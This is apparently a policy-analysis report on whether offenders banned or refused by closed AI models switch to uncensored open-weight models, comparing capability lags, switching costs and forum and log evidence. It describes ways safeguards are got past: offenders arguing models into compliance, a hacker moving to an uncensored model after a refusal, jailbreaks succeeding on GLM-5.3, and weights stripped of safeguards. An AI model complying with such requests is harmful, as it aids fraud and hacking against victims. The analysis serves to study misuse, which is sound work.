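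*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that airport metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. The increases exceed the decrease, but the difference is not the overall effect on terrorism, because other categories, such as threats, also declined.

Enders and Sandler later set out the reasoning in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001). They suppose that a group divides limited money and people among types of attack until another dollar spent on any of them would bring the same expected gain. Metal detectors mean that a hijacking takes more money and people, so the group shifts towards kidnappings or killings. Freezing its bank accounts would leave it with less to spend on every type of attack. By this reasoning, banning a scam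 network from one AI model makes that model harder for it to use, while seizing its money would hurt it whichever model it used.

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) combined five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by an average of 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. Pooling all the results gave a fall of about one attack per period, with a margin of error that included zero. The paper describes this pooling as illustrative only, because the studies covered different lengths of time and their results were not always independent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening as "promising", but only for its effect on hijackings.

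Researchers have no comparison group because no part of the world went without the detectors for long. Terrorism was also changing for many other reasons in the 1970s. The raw totals don't show whether attackers switched methods either. US government figures that Sandler reproduces show 558 international incidents in 1972, 345 in 1973 and 457 in 1976. The evidence for substitution is that particular types of attack rose after the detectors arrived, while hijackings fell and stayed down.

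Some of the substitutes were more harmful than the attacks they replaced. After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets dropped from about eight per quarter to just over three. But according to Sandler, assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the secured compounds increased, whereas attacks on the embassies had usually injured nobody. Terrorists also evaded metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid. News coverage then spread these ideas to other groups, much as online instructions can spread a method of getting past an AI safeguard.

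Like downloadable models, the alternatives were permanent, since no government can withdraw kidnapping as a method. The comparison is otherwise poor, because a kidnapping takes people, planning and physical risk, and these groups were far more determined than most people who misuse chatbots.

### Communities that left Reddit

Reddit took action against r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both communities set up their own websites, thedonald.win and incels.co, and urged members to move there.

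*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) compares the communities before and after the move. The researchers looked for sudden changes in daily activity when the communities moved, and traced changes in individual users' behaviour. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new site than on Reddit. But users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after they moved.

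The average on the new site could have become more extreme simply because moderate members did not move there. Tracking the same people over time helps to rule this out, but it cannot show how they would have behaved if Reddit had not acted. A fall in posts on the new site also doesn't show how many people stopped posting, since some may have continued in other parts of Reddit or elsewhere.

In one respect, this case is the most like tool switching of the five, because the users moved from a place where a company enforced rules to one that they ran themselves. But people join a forum because others are there, so each member who stays behind makes the new site less attractive to the rest. An open-weight model, by contrast, works just as well if only one person downloads it.

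### When restriction worked, failed or backfired

None of these studies measured the share of people who stopped altogether, so the table gives the nearest available evidence. Its entries for closeness, cost and motive are judgements based on the details above.

| Case | Closeness of the substitute | Cost of moving | Strength of motive | Share that stopped | Harm done by those who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
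| Booters | Very close: rival booters | Low | Weak for many customers | Unknown; attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks after the 2022 seizures | No clear change |
| Darknet markets | Very close: rival markets | Low for active traders, higher for occasional ones | Strong for regular sellers, mixed for buyers | Unknown; closures mainly affected low-activity users | Not measured |
| OxyContin | Close in effect: heroin | Moderate: needs an illegal supplier | Very strong among dependent users | Unknown | More, mostly to themselves |
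| Metal detectors | Moderate: other attacks with the same political aims | Moderate | Very strong | Unknown; no clear fall in total attacks | More, where assassinations increased |
| Reddit communities | Close, but with fewer members | Low | Strong among core members | Unknown; activity fell in both communities | More hostile in one of the two |

The cases in the table suggest that restrictions can reduce use even when substitutes are easy to find. Moving to another booter or darknet market was easy, yet some people stopped for a time after both kinds of takedown. Strength of motive explains the results better than ease of substitution. People who had little at stake dropped out over small inconveniences, while regular traders, dependent drug users and terrorists went to some trouble to continue. A ban from a closed model is therefore likely to stop a larger share of curious or impulsive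 users than of people who make a living from crime. If a small number of professionals cause most of the damage, the number of people who stop will overstate the harm prevented.

Restrictions backfired when people switched to a more dangerous alternative, as with heroin and assassinations. The same could happen with AI if a ban pushed someone towards a more harmful tool or crime, though switching to a less capable open-weight model would usually reduce the harm. Another risk is retaliation. After the Dutch police helped take down the booter service Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks.

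Some of the better results came from measures that influenced customers, whichever supplier they used. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to climb. The effect faded soon after the adverts ended, but they had cost only a few thousand pounds. Fear of prosecution can deter someone from misusing any tool, including a downloaded model, whereas closing an account only blocks access to one service.

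Attacks took six weeks to recover after the 2022 seizures, but that may be a poor guide to how long a ban from a closed AI model would delay someone. Booter operators had to buy new web addresses, rebuild their sites and win back customers, and police could then seize the new sites too. A banned user could switch to an open-weight model that is already available. The delay would last only as long as they needed to set it up and get useful results, and the developer that banned them could not interrupt them again.

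But for unskilled users, that delay could be long. Booter customers paid for attacks because they could not or did not want to run the software themselves, and most seem to have kept paying after Mirai became free. People like them would probably look for a seller who hosts an open-weight model and charges for access. Such a seller needs customers, payments and a web address, all of which the authorities can target.

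## How good are open-weight substitutes, and what do they cost an offender?

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are close to the best closed ones at general work such as programming. They are further behind at hacking, especially in long attacks that a model must carry out alone. The gap hardly matters for openly fraudulent requests, because closed models refuse them and uncensored open-weight models usually don't. Most offenders could also afford to switch, and would mainly lose convenience and reliability.

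### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability lag using a general index of AI ability. For each major open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but offenders could not have used those.

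Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at about three months (*Open-weight models*), so the general gap does not seem to be closing.

Scores on public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. An essay from May 2026, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. The essay also notes that private tests may underrate open-weight models, because testers often use them through outside hosting companies, which may run them in a degraded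 form.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That six-month gap fits the longer estimates, so open-weight models seem to lag closed ones by three to six months on general work.

### How much worse they are at hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open-weight and closed models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open-weight models four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

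The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out how a program operates without its source code. The tasks range from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones that require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

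The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The main test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking in its own time.

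AISI treats these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stopped making progress because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder for every model to attack.

A model can be only months behind the leading models and still be much less capable if they have just improved sharply. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that the institute had recorded. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for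 the top American models. Yet on the general index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release.

Z.AI narrowed the gap with closed models in August with GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking and found that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is no shorter than the British estimate from July. The comparison gives no sign that the lag is still shrinking, but it doesn't prove that the shrinking has stopped, because the two groups used different tests.

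An open-weight model six months behind the leaders can still break into widely used software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser. For each release, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The computing cost about $1,000 per release, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent releases also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in late October after the researchers reported it.

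Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments before they could attack a release for $1,000. An organised group could have paid for that preparation, though a lone offender could not, and anyone who later obtained the group's set-up would pay only the $1,000. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded.

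### What closed models refuse to do

These comparisons measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. An offender has to compare the open-weight model with the help a closed model would actually provide, and closed models often provide none for openly criminal requests.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* tested 14 text-based models on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Each scenario had versions for a person without technical skills, a skilled person and an organised group. The tests followed a fraud through several stages, because real offenders rarely get what they need from a single question. The framework scored responses in two ways, using criteria developed with law-enforcement experts. The actionability score rated whether an offender could use the material directly, and the information access score rated whether the model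 had gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would.

Across more than 20,000 runs, 88.5% of answers scored low on actionability and 67.5% scored low on information access. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Uncensored models helped substantially more than closed ones, which consistently refused harmful requests.

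AISI concluded that text-based models currently give limited practical help with fraud. That is true of the average answer, but the average includes many refusals, and an offender can try several models and use the one that helps most. But the tests scored answers, not completed frauds, so even the more helpful models may not help anyone steal more money. They also left out images, audio and video, such as the forged passports that the Cambodian romance scammers made with ChatGPT.

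Larger and newer models did not give more help with fraud in these tests, and neither did models with web search or extended reasoning. The help a model gave depended on whether it had working safeguards. The capability lag therefore hardly matters for plainly fraudulent requests. An uncensored model a year or more out of date could still help a fraudster more than the newest closed model, which would refuse.

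Closed models are less likely to refuse requests that look innocent. The Cambodian network asked ChatGPT to translate messages, and a translation request alone gives no grounds for refusal. In the fraud study, breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking parts produced more help than asking openly, though usually not much that an offender could use. For work of this kind, offenders can use a closed model until its provider notices the pattern and bans them. An open-weight replacement then has to compete on the quality of its writing, which probably does depend on the model's size and age.

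In hacking, too, a weaker open-weight model may be more useful for an openly malicious task than a stronger closed one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and designed the tests itself, but outside evidence is consistent with its results. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. A security consultant also told Axios that, in the month GLM-5.2 was released, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around its restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

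### Where uncensored models come from

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but most offenders don't need to, because other people have already done it and shared the results. Many of the altered models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model repositories there and identified a growing number of altered models. (The 8,608 is the number that the researchers looked through, not the number of uncensored models.)

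Some uncensored models are popular. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 showed 437,000 downloads for one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and about 62,000 for another with 35 billion. Both are small compared with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

Download counts are a poor measure of crime. One person or program can download a model many times, and people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, including writing violent fiction and doing security research. But criminals do use some copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes malicious services that covertly run on uncensored models. An offender can use a model through such a service without knowing how to install it or which model it is.

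### What switching costs

To run a model, a computer needs enough fast memory to hold its weights. Users can compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter, with some loss of accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Someone who already owns such a computer pays only for electricity.

A home model of this kind is well behind the leaders, but in August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that still holds, a good home computer can now run a model roughly as capable as the leading closed models of late 2025. An offender with more money can get closer to the frontier. A developer's blog post, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, estimates that the hardware to run GLM-5.3-flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, costs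 about $5,000 to $15,000.

The largest models need far more memory. Even compressed, GLM-5.2 would take up about 370 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Few offenders would buy machines that big, but they could rent them. Suppose a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory rents for $3 an hour. Eight of them could hold GLM-5.2 and would cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day. Kimi K3 would need about 24 chips, at roughly $1,700 a day. A scam operation with dozens of staff could pay this, particularly if it rented only during working hours, but a teenager who wants to attack an opponent in a game would not.

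An offender who moves to an open-weight model run by a hosting company will usually save money. Hosting is the cheapest way to use a large open-weight model because the company spreads the cost of the machines over many customers. AISI compared advertised prices for the models it tested. One long run on the simulated company network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

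But a company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers, just as a closed model's provider can. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Publishing the weights ended that control, except on Z.AI's own service. There, GLM-5.3-flash refuses to explain how to build a pipe bomb, according to jyn.dev.

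It is less clear how carefully hosting companies monitor the use of their models. Ament and colleagues built their Firefox attacks through such companies, including Z.AI itself, and triggered no refusals or other safeguards. They had described the work as a security exercise, but their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. The hosts may have kept records that would help the police later, but they did not stop the researchers from building the attacks.

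Ready-made programs let people without programming experience run a small open-weight model at home. Running a very large one across several rented machines takes someone who can administer servers, and a mistake means paying for machines that sit idle. Many organised groups will have or be able to hire such a person, who only has to work out the setup once.

Offenders also lose the tools that come with a closed model. A subscription usually includes web search, image generation and software agents that can operate a computer for hours. Users of a downloaded model must assemble these tools themselves and make them work together. AISI thinks its results slightly understate the ability of open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An offender would have to make that effort to get the missing performance.

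Buying access from a criminal seller avoids most of this work, but the buyer has to trust the seller. A seller can charge a high price for a small model that anyone could download free, or take the money and disappear. The buyer can't easily check which model is answering or report a fraud to the police. The seller can also read everything the buyer types, including victims' names and bank details, and may be an informant. These risks follow from how such sales work, but how often they deter buyers is unknown.

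| Route | Money | Skill | Main drawback | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on a home computer | Little beyond a computer they may already own | Low | Weaker results | Nobody else |
| Lighter version of a leading model on bought hardware | $5,000–15,000 for GLM-5.3-flash | Moderate | Large payment in advance | Nobody else |
| Very large model on rented machines | About $580 a day for GLM-5.2 at the assumed rental price | High | Difficult to set up and maintain | Normally nobody, but the rental company has an account and payment details |
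| Very large model from a hosting company | Often less than a closed model | Low | The host may keep records or close the account | The host |
| Service from a criminal seller | Set by the seller | Low | Risk of fraud or exposure | The seller, and any host the seller uses |

The entries for skill and drawbacks are judgements, but they suggest that an offender can't have a leading model, complete privacy and no technical work all at once. With the easy ways to use a very large model, someone else could see the requests, while the private ways require either settling for a weaker model or having more money and skill.

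### Which tasks have a near-equal substitute

An open-weight substitute already exists for ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of realistic programming jobs, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are Moonshot's own figures, and the company chose which tests to show. Even so, someone who needs a fake banking website or a program to manage stolen passwords would probably notice little difference between Kimi and the closed models.

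In hacking, how well open-weight models substitute for closed ones depends on the stage of the attack. They are nearly as good at finding flaws in software. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Z.AI's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a less favourable test, the security company Semgrep found the model behind the current leaders but level with the previous generation, for about a seventh of the price (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*).

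GLM-5.3 does much worse than Mythos 5 at turning a flaw into a working attack. It scored 54.4% on a test of this skill, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In another test, with a six-hour limit, it completed 130 tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.AI had an incentive to present its model well, so the shortfall is probably real.

Open-weight models are still weakest at long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. This would also be a problem for a criminal, since a model that strays from its instructions during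 a break-in may alert the victim.

Developers can affect which substitutes exist. Maier describes how Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model should therefore be nearly as good as its closed rivals at programming but less useful to a hacker. It may not be much less useful, however. Ament and colleagues thought, from early test results, that it might still be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they did on Firefox. People who download the weights can also retrain the model, which could restore some of the lost ability.

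For most written fraud, there is probably already an open-weight model that works nearly as well as the closed ones, although nobody has directly compared how much money fraudsters make with each. A romance scammer needs messages that a lonely person will believe. Once a model writes well enough for that, a better one adds little, and the scammer can keep using the same downloaded copy for years. Hackers lose more than scammers do when they lose access to the best closed models, because their needs keep changing. Software companies use the newest closed models to find and repair flaws, so a hacker using an open-weight model that is six months behind may find that the easiest flaws have already been fixed.

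## Which cybercriminals change tools when a closed model blocks them?

Open-weight models can already do much of what a fraudster or hacker needs, and most offenders could afford to use one. It is harder to find out whether they switch when a closed model blocks them. In the clearest recorded case, a capable hacker moved to an uncensored model and succeeded. Novices seem more likely to keep arguing with the same chatbot or to fall back on ready-made tools. Scam centres often try to regain access to closed models, and Chinese state operators already use open-weight models alongside closed ones.

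A closed model can refuse a request, or its provider can ban the user. Most of the evidence on how criminals react concerns refusals. A refused user can try again at once, so a single refusal probably drives away fewer people than a ban does. But refusals are far more common, and some users may leave in frustration before the provider bans them.

### What offenders say on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how AI has spread among users of underground forums. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts, for AI-related words. After they dropped everything from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, they had 97,895 threads, the last from December 2025.

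The researchers chose about 3,200 of these threads to read closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a computer program had identified, and a small open-weight model selected the other 2,600 or so as relevant to AI-assisted programming. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant, and the rest made programming look far more important than it was. The two smaller samples gave a better idea of what forum members did with AI, which was mostly low-level fraud and schemes for making easy money. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

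In the early threads, forum members sometimes got mainstream chatbots to ignore their restrictions. After late 2024 they were mostly frustrated, because working methods became hard to find and usually failed within a week. Members then turned to discussing open-weight models that run offline, where a method keeps working because the developer cannot update the user's copy. But they found these models slower and much less useful, and complained about the amount of computing power required. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are a real obstacle for novices, even though determined users can get round them.

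The timing suggests that safeguards pushed some people towards open-weight models. However, the researchers tracked changes in what members discussed. They did not follow individual members from one tool to another or count how many ran a model at home. DeepSeek also released an open-weight model, R1, in January 2025, which would have got people talking about such models even if ChatGPT had refused no requests.

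Some sellers offered chatbots built for crime, which forum members call "dark AI". Many members asked for free access to these services, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. When one well-publicised service closed, people who said they had developed it admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They had built it on GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download.

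The failure of these services suggests that beginners need not only a model that will discuss crime, but also enough knowledge to ask for the right things and notice wrong answers. Experienced programmers have that knowledge, but they mainly used AI to check errors and write routine code, which closed models rarely refuse to do. So the people whom safeguards blocked most often had the least to gain from an unrestricted model.

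Novices can also manage without AI. Forum members have long sold or given away ready-made attack scripts, and Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users got more out of these than out of AI-written code. Many newcomers also want the company of other hackers, which a chatbot can't replace. A blocked novice may therefore turn to the scripts and forum friends they would have relied on before 2022. The block would then prevent only the extra harm the novice could have done with AI, which seems to have been small in most of these discussions.

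Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) also covered elite forums that admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Using data from the threat-intelligence company Flare Systems, they reviewed summaries of 12,707 threads from the first seven months of 2025 and kept 163 conversations, with 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They rated the technical level of 40% of the conversations as low, 28% as medium and 32% as high.

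Contributors liked open-weight models because the models had fewer restrictions and nobody could watch what users did with them. Experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic monitored conversations and cooperated with the police. Some offenders may therefore avoid closed models without ever being blocked, and no provider would have a record of them.

Even so, worries about operational security made up only 3.2% of the material that Dupont and colleagues coded, compared with 12.8% for ways of getting round the restrictions on mainstream models. Many contributors also thought a model on a home computer was a poor substitute. One told the others in June 2025 that they would "never get even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial model.

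Lawful AI products came up in 61 of the conversations. ChatGPT appeared in 32 of these, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. The DeepSeek mentions are weak evidence of tool switching, because the company offers its model as an online chatbot as well as a download, and many of the people who mentioned it may never have downloaded anything. People may also have mentioned any of these products without using them.

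Forum posts have other weaknesses as evidence. Dupont and colleagues warn that some contributors were probably security analysts posing as criminals, and that offenders may keep their best methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues respond to the second concern by arguing that if AI had greatly helped cybercriminals, someone would have started selling tools and guides on the forums. This is a good argument about methods that many people could use, but a weaker one about a group that makes more money by keeping a method secret.

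### What Talos found in offenders' logs

Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about safeguards in August 2026. Its researchers read what offenders had typed to AI models, as well as what they said about the models. Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store a log of requests on the user's computer, and some offenders had left their logs exposed.

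These tools mostly connect to closed models, so the logs come mainly from users of closed models. Talos found that most of these users got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. Refusals often made little difference to the outcome.

One person who knew little about programming relied on a model to write all the software for denial-of-service attacks from hijacked Android televisions. The model built the basic software before the purpose became obvious. By the time it began to refuse, the person had a working tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions. In the exchanges that Talos describes, they kept arguing with the same model rather than moving to another, insisting that the televisions were their own test machines. The refusals still had some effect, because the person could not fix the software alone and had to persuade the model again each time something broke.

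A Spanish-speaking hacker reacted differently. The hacker had set up an automated agent to look for weaknesses in the small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. When the first model refused, the hacker spent a lot of time trying to change its answer, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one attack, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal.

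This is the best direct evidence of an offender changing tools because of a safeguard, since the same person attempted the same task with both models. The refusal delayed the hacker but did not prevent the attack. But this is only one case, and the hacker was responding to a refusal, not a ban. Talos does not name the uncensored model or say where it ran, so the hacker may have used a hosting company that could have monitored the requests.

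The Telegram hacker had also given the agent detailed instructions and a method for testing each app, and could move both to a new model. The attacker with the televisions had only a conversation and some code they did not understand. Someone like that would find it harder to continue with another model, particularly a weaker one.

Other skilled offenders had no need to switch, because the model they were using did what they asked. Talos found that the operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that the model refused their requests. A low rate of switching among skilled hackers therefore would not show that they were unwilling to change tools, because it could mean that safeguards failed to stop them.

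Refusals were also inconsistent, which gave people a reason to keep using the model. A Brazilian security tester, whose work was partly legitimate, left logs of 64 sessions. The model declined to run one attack on a live website without written permission, but in another session it wrote and launched a program that tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked. Someone like this can drop the refused task and continue with the rest without looking for another model.

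### Signs of a move towards open-weight models

The security company ReliaQuest judges that criminals' more lasting preference seems to be shifting towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. This judgement appears in *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a chapter of its June 2026 report *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks*, which draws on attacks the company investigated and on forum discussions.

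According to ReliaQuest, offenders know that uncensored models are less capable than the leading closed ones, and many accept this. An uncensored model responds more predictably, can run in private and does not depend on a company that might end the session. An offender with a long job may prefer a fairly good model that finishes it to an excellent one that stops halfway. Cornish and Clarke's theory would predict this preference, because offenders care about reliability as well as ability.

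This is ReliaQuest's own reading of the forums, and the company sells protection against the attacks it describes. It does not say how many posts it examined or how many people preferred each kind of model, and it gives no earlier figures to measure a shift against. But it tempers the alarm by arguing that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile if they push offenders onto weaker models. Hughes and colleagues also saw a change in the same direction in forum discussions after late 2024.

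ReliaQuest found that offenders still wanted closed models for high-quality writing and in-depth research, and that some were willing to pay for accounts with fewer restrictions. Many offenders probably use both closed and uncensored models, so a "switch" may only mean that they use uncensored models for more of their work.

### Groups that already use several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning groups that seemed to use more than one model. In 2024, OpenAI broke up a covert propaganda operation it called A2Z. Anthropic later exposed a propaganda operation on its own service, and OpenAI linked that operation to the same actor.

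OpenAI presents this as an example of offenders moving between models. If the group switched to Claude because it had lost ChatGPT, the ban displaced it from one closed model to another. But the group may not have started using the two models in the order that the companies discovered it. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* interprets the discovery as a sign that the group was using both.

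The cause is also uncertain in a case involving an open-weight model. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. The hackers also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek. They still had access to ChatGPT when they asked, so the ban can't have been why they were considering a second model. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead with the plan, or which model they used if they did.

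A Russian propaganda operation called Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. This time it used ChatGPT mainly for text and made far fewer images with it. It had ChatGPT write video scripts, then instructions that seemed to be for another company's video generator. The operation may have gone elsewhere because of the earlier ban, or because it wanted a particular kind of video. Its most popular video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that the videos on its YouTube channel had spread further.

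OpenAI says that large scam centres also very often try to restart after being disrupted, while changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection. Most scammers asked for simple things such as translation, and one centre, probably in Myanmar, also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory beds. As long as a scam centre can open new accounts, it has little reason to set up its own model for such innocent-looking work.

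OpenAI is more likely to notice a scam centre that returns to its models than one that downloads a model, so returning may look like the more common response in its reports.

State operators have the most alternatives. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. By the end of the month the user had returned with a report on a campaign already under way, so the refusal seems to have caused little delay.

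OpenAI found memes from the campaign on the art website Pixiv, where one account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. They did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the operators probably used another image generator. The user also described a wider programme of covert operations that ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. OpenAI does not connect either model to the campaign against the prime minister, and the operators may have been using them long before ChatGPT refused.

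ChatGPT's refusal probably had little effect on the harm in this case, because the campaign reached hardly anyone even with other tools. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had no likes or replies, and according to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

State operators sometimes choose ChatGPT even though other models are available, as did two Chinese propaganda groups that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. One of the groups seems to have worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused to write insults about a Chinese dissident for this group, but that the group also used it for routine tasks such as extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets.

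One possible explanation is that employees choose their own tools. In 2025, OpenAI thought other accounts linked to the Chinese government belonged to individuals who had started using ChatGPT on their own, not to institutions that had adopted it. If so, a ban may change one employee's routine but not which models the organisation runs.

### Why the forum studies and the logs disagree

Hughes and colleagues think that safeguards hold back cybercrime, mainly by novices and at large scale. Talos found that safeguards offered little protection, but its most serious cases involve skilled people, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Both found that AI helps experienced offenders most.

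The offenders also asked for different things. Forum members often wanted a chatbot to discuss openly illegal subjects, which closed models are fairly good at refusing to do. Many of the people in Talos's logs used programming tools to test websites for weaknesses, which security professionals do every day with their clients' permission. A model can't reliably check whether a user has that permission, so a provider that blocked all such requests would also block the professionals.

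AI changed between the two studies. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that could run the day-to-day work of a criminal business. By August 2026, Talos was reading logs in which agents carried out more than 4,200 commands in two sessions. A safeguard that frustrated someone copying code out of a chatbot in 2025 may be less effective against an agent that does most of the work itself.

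Open-weight models improved over the same period, so the forum complaints about their quality are partly out of date. The complaints about hardware are less outdated, at least for the strongest models. Better models may also help novices more than models did in 2025, though the novices in Talos's logs still produced limited tools and struggled to repair them.

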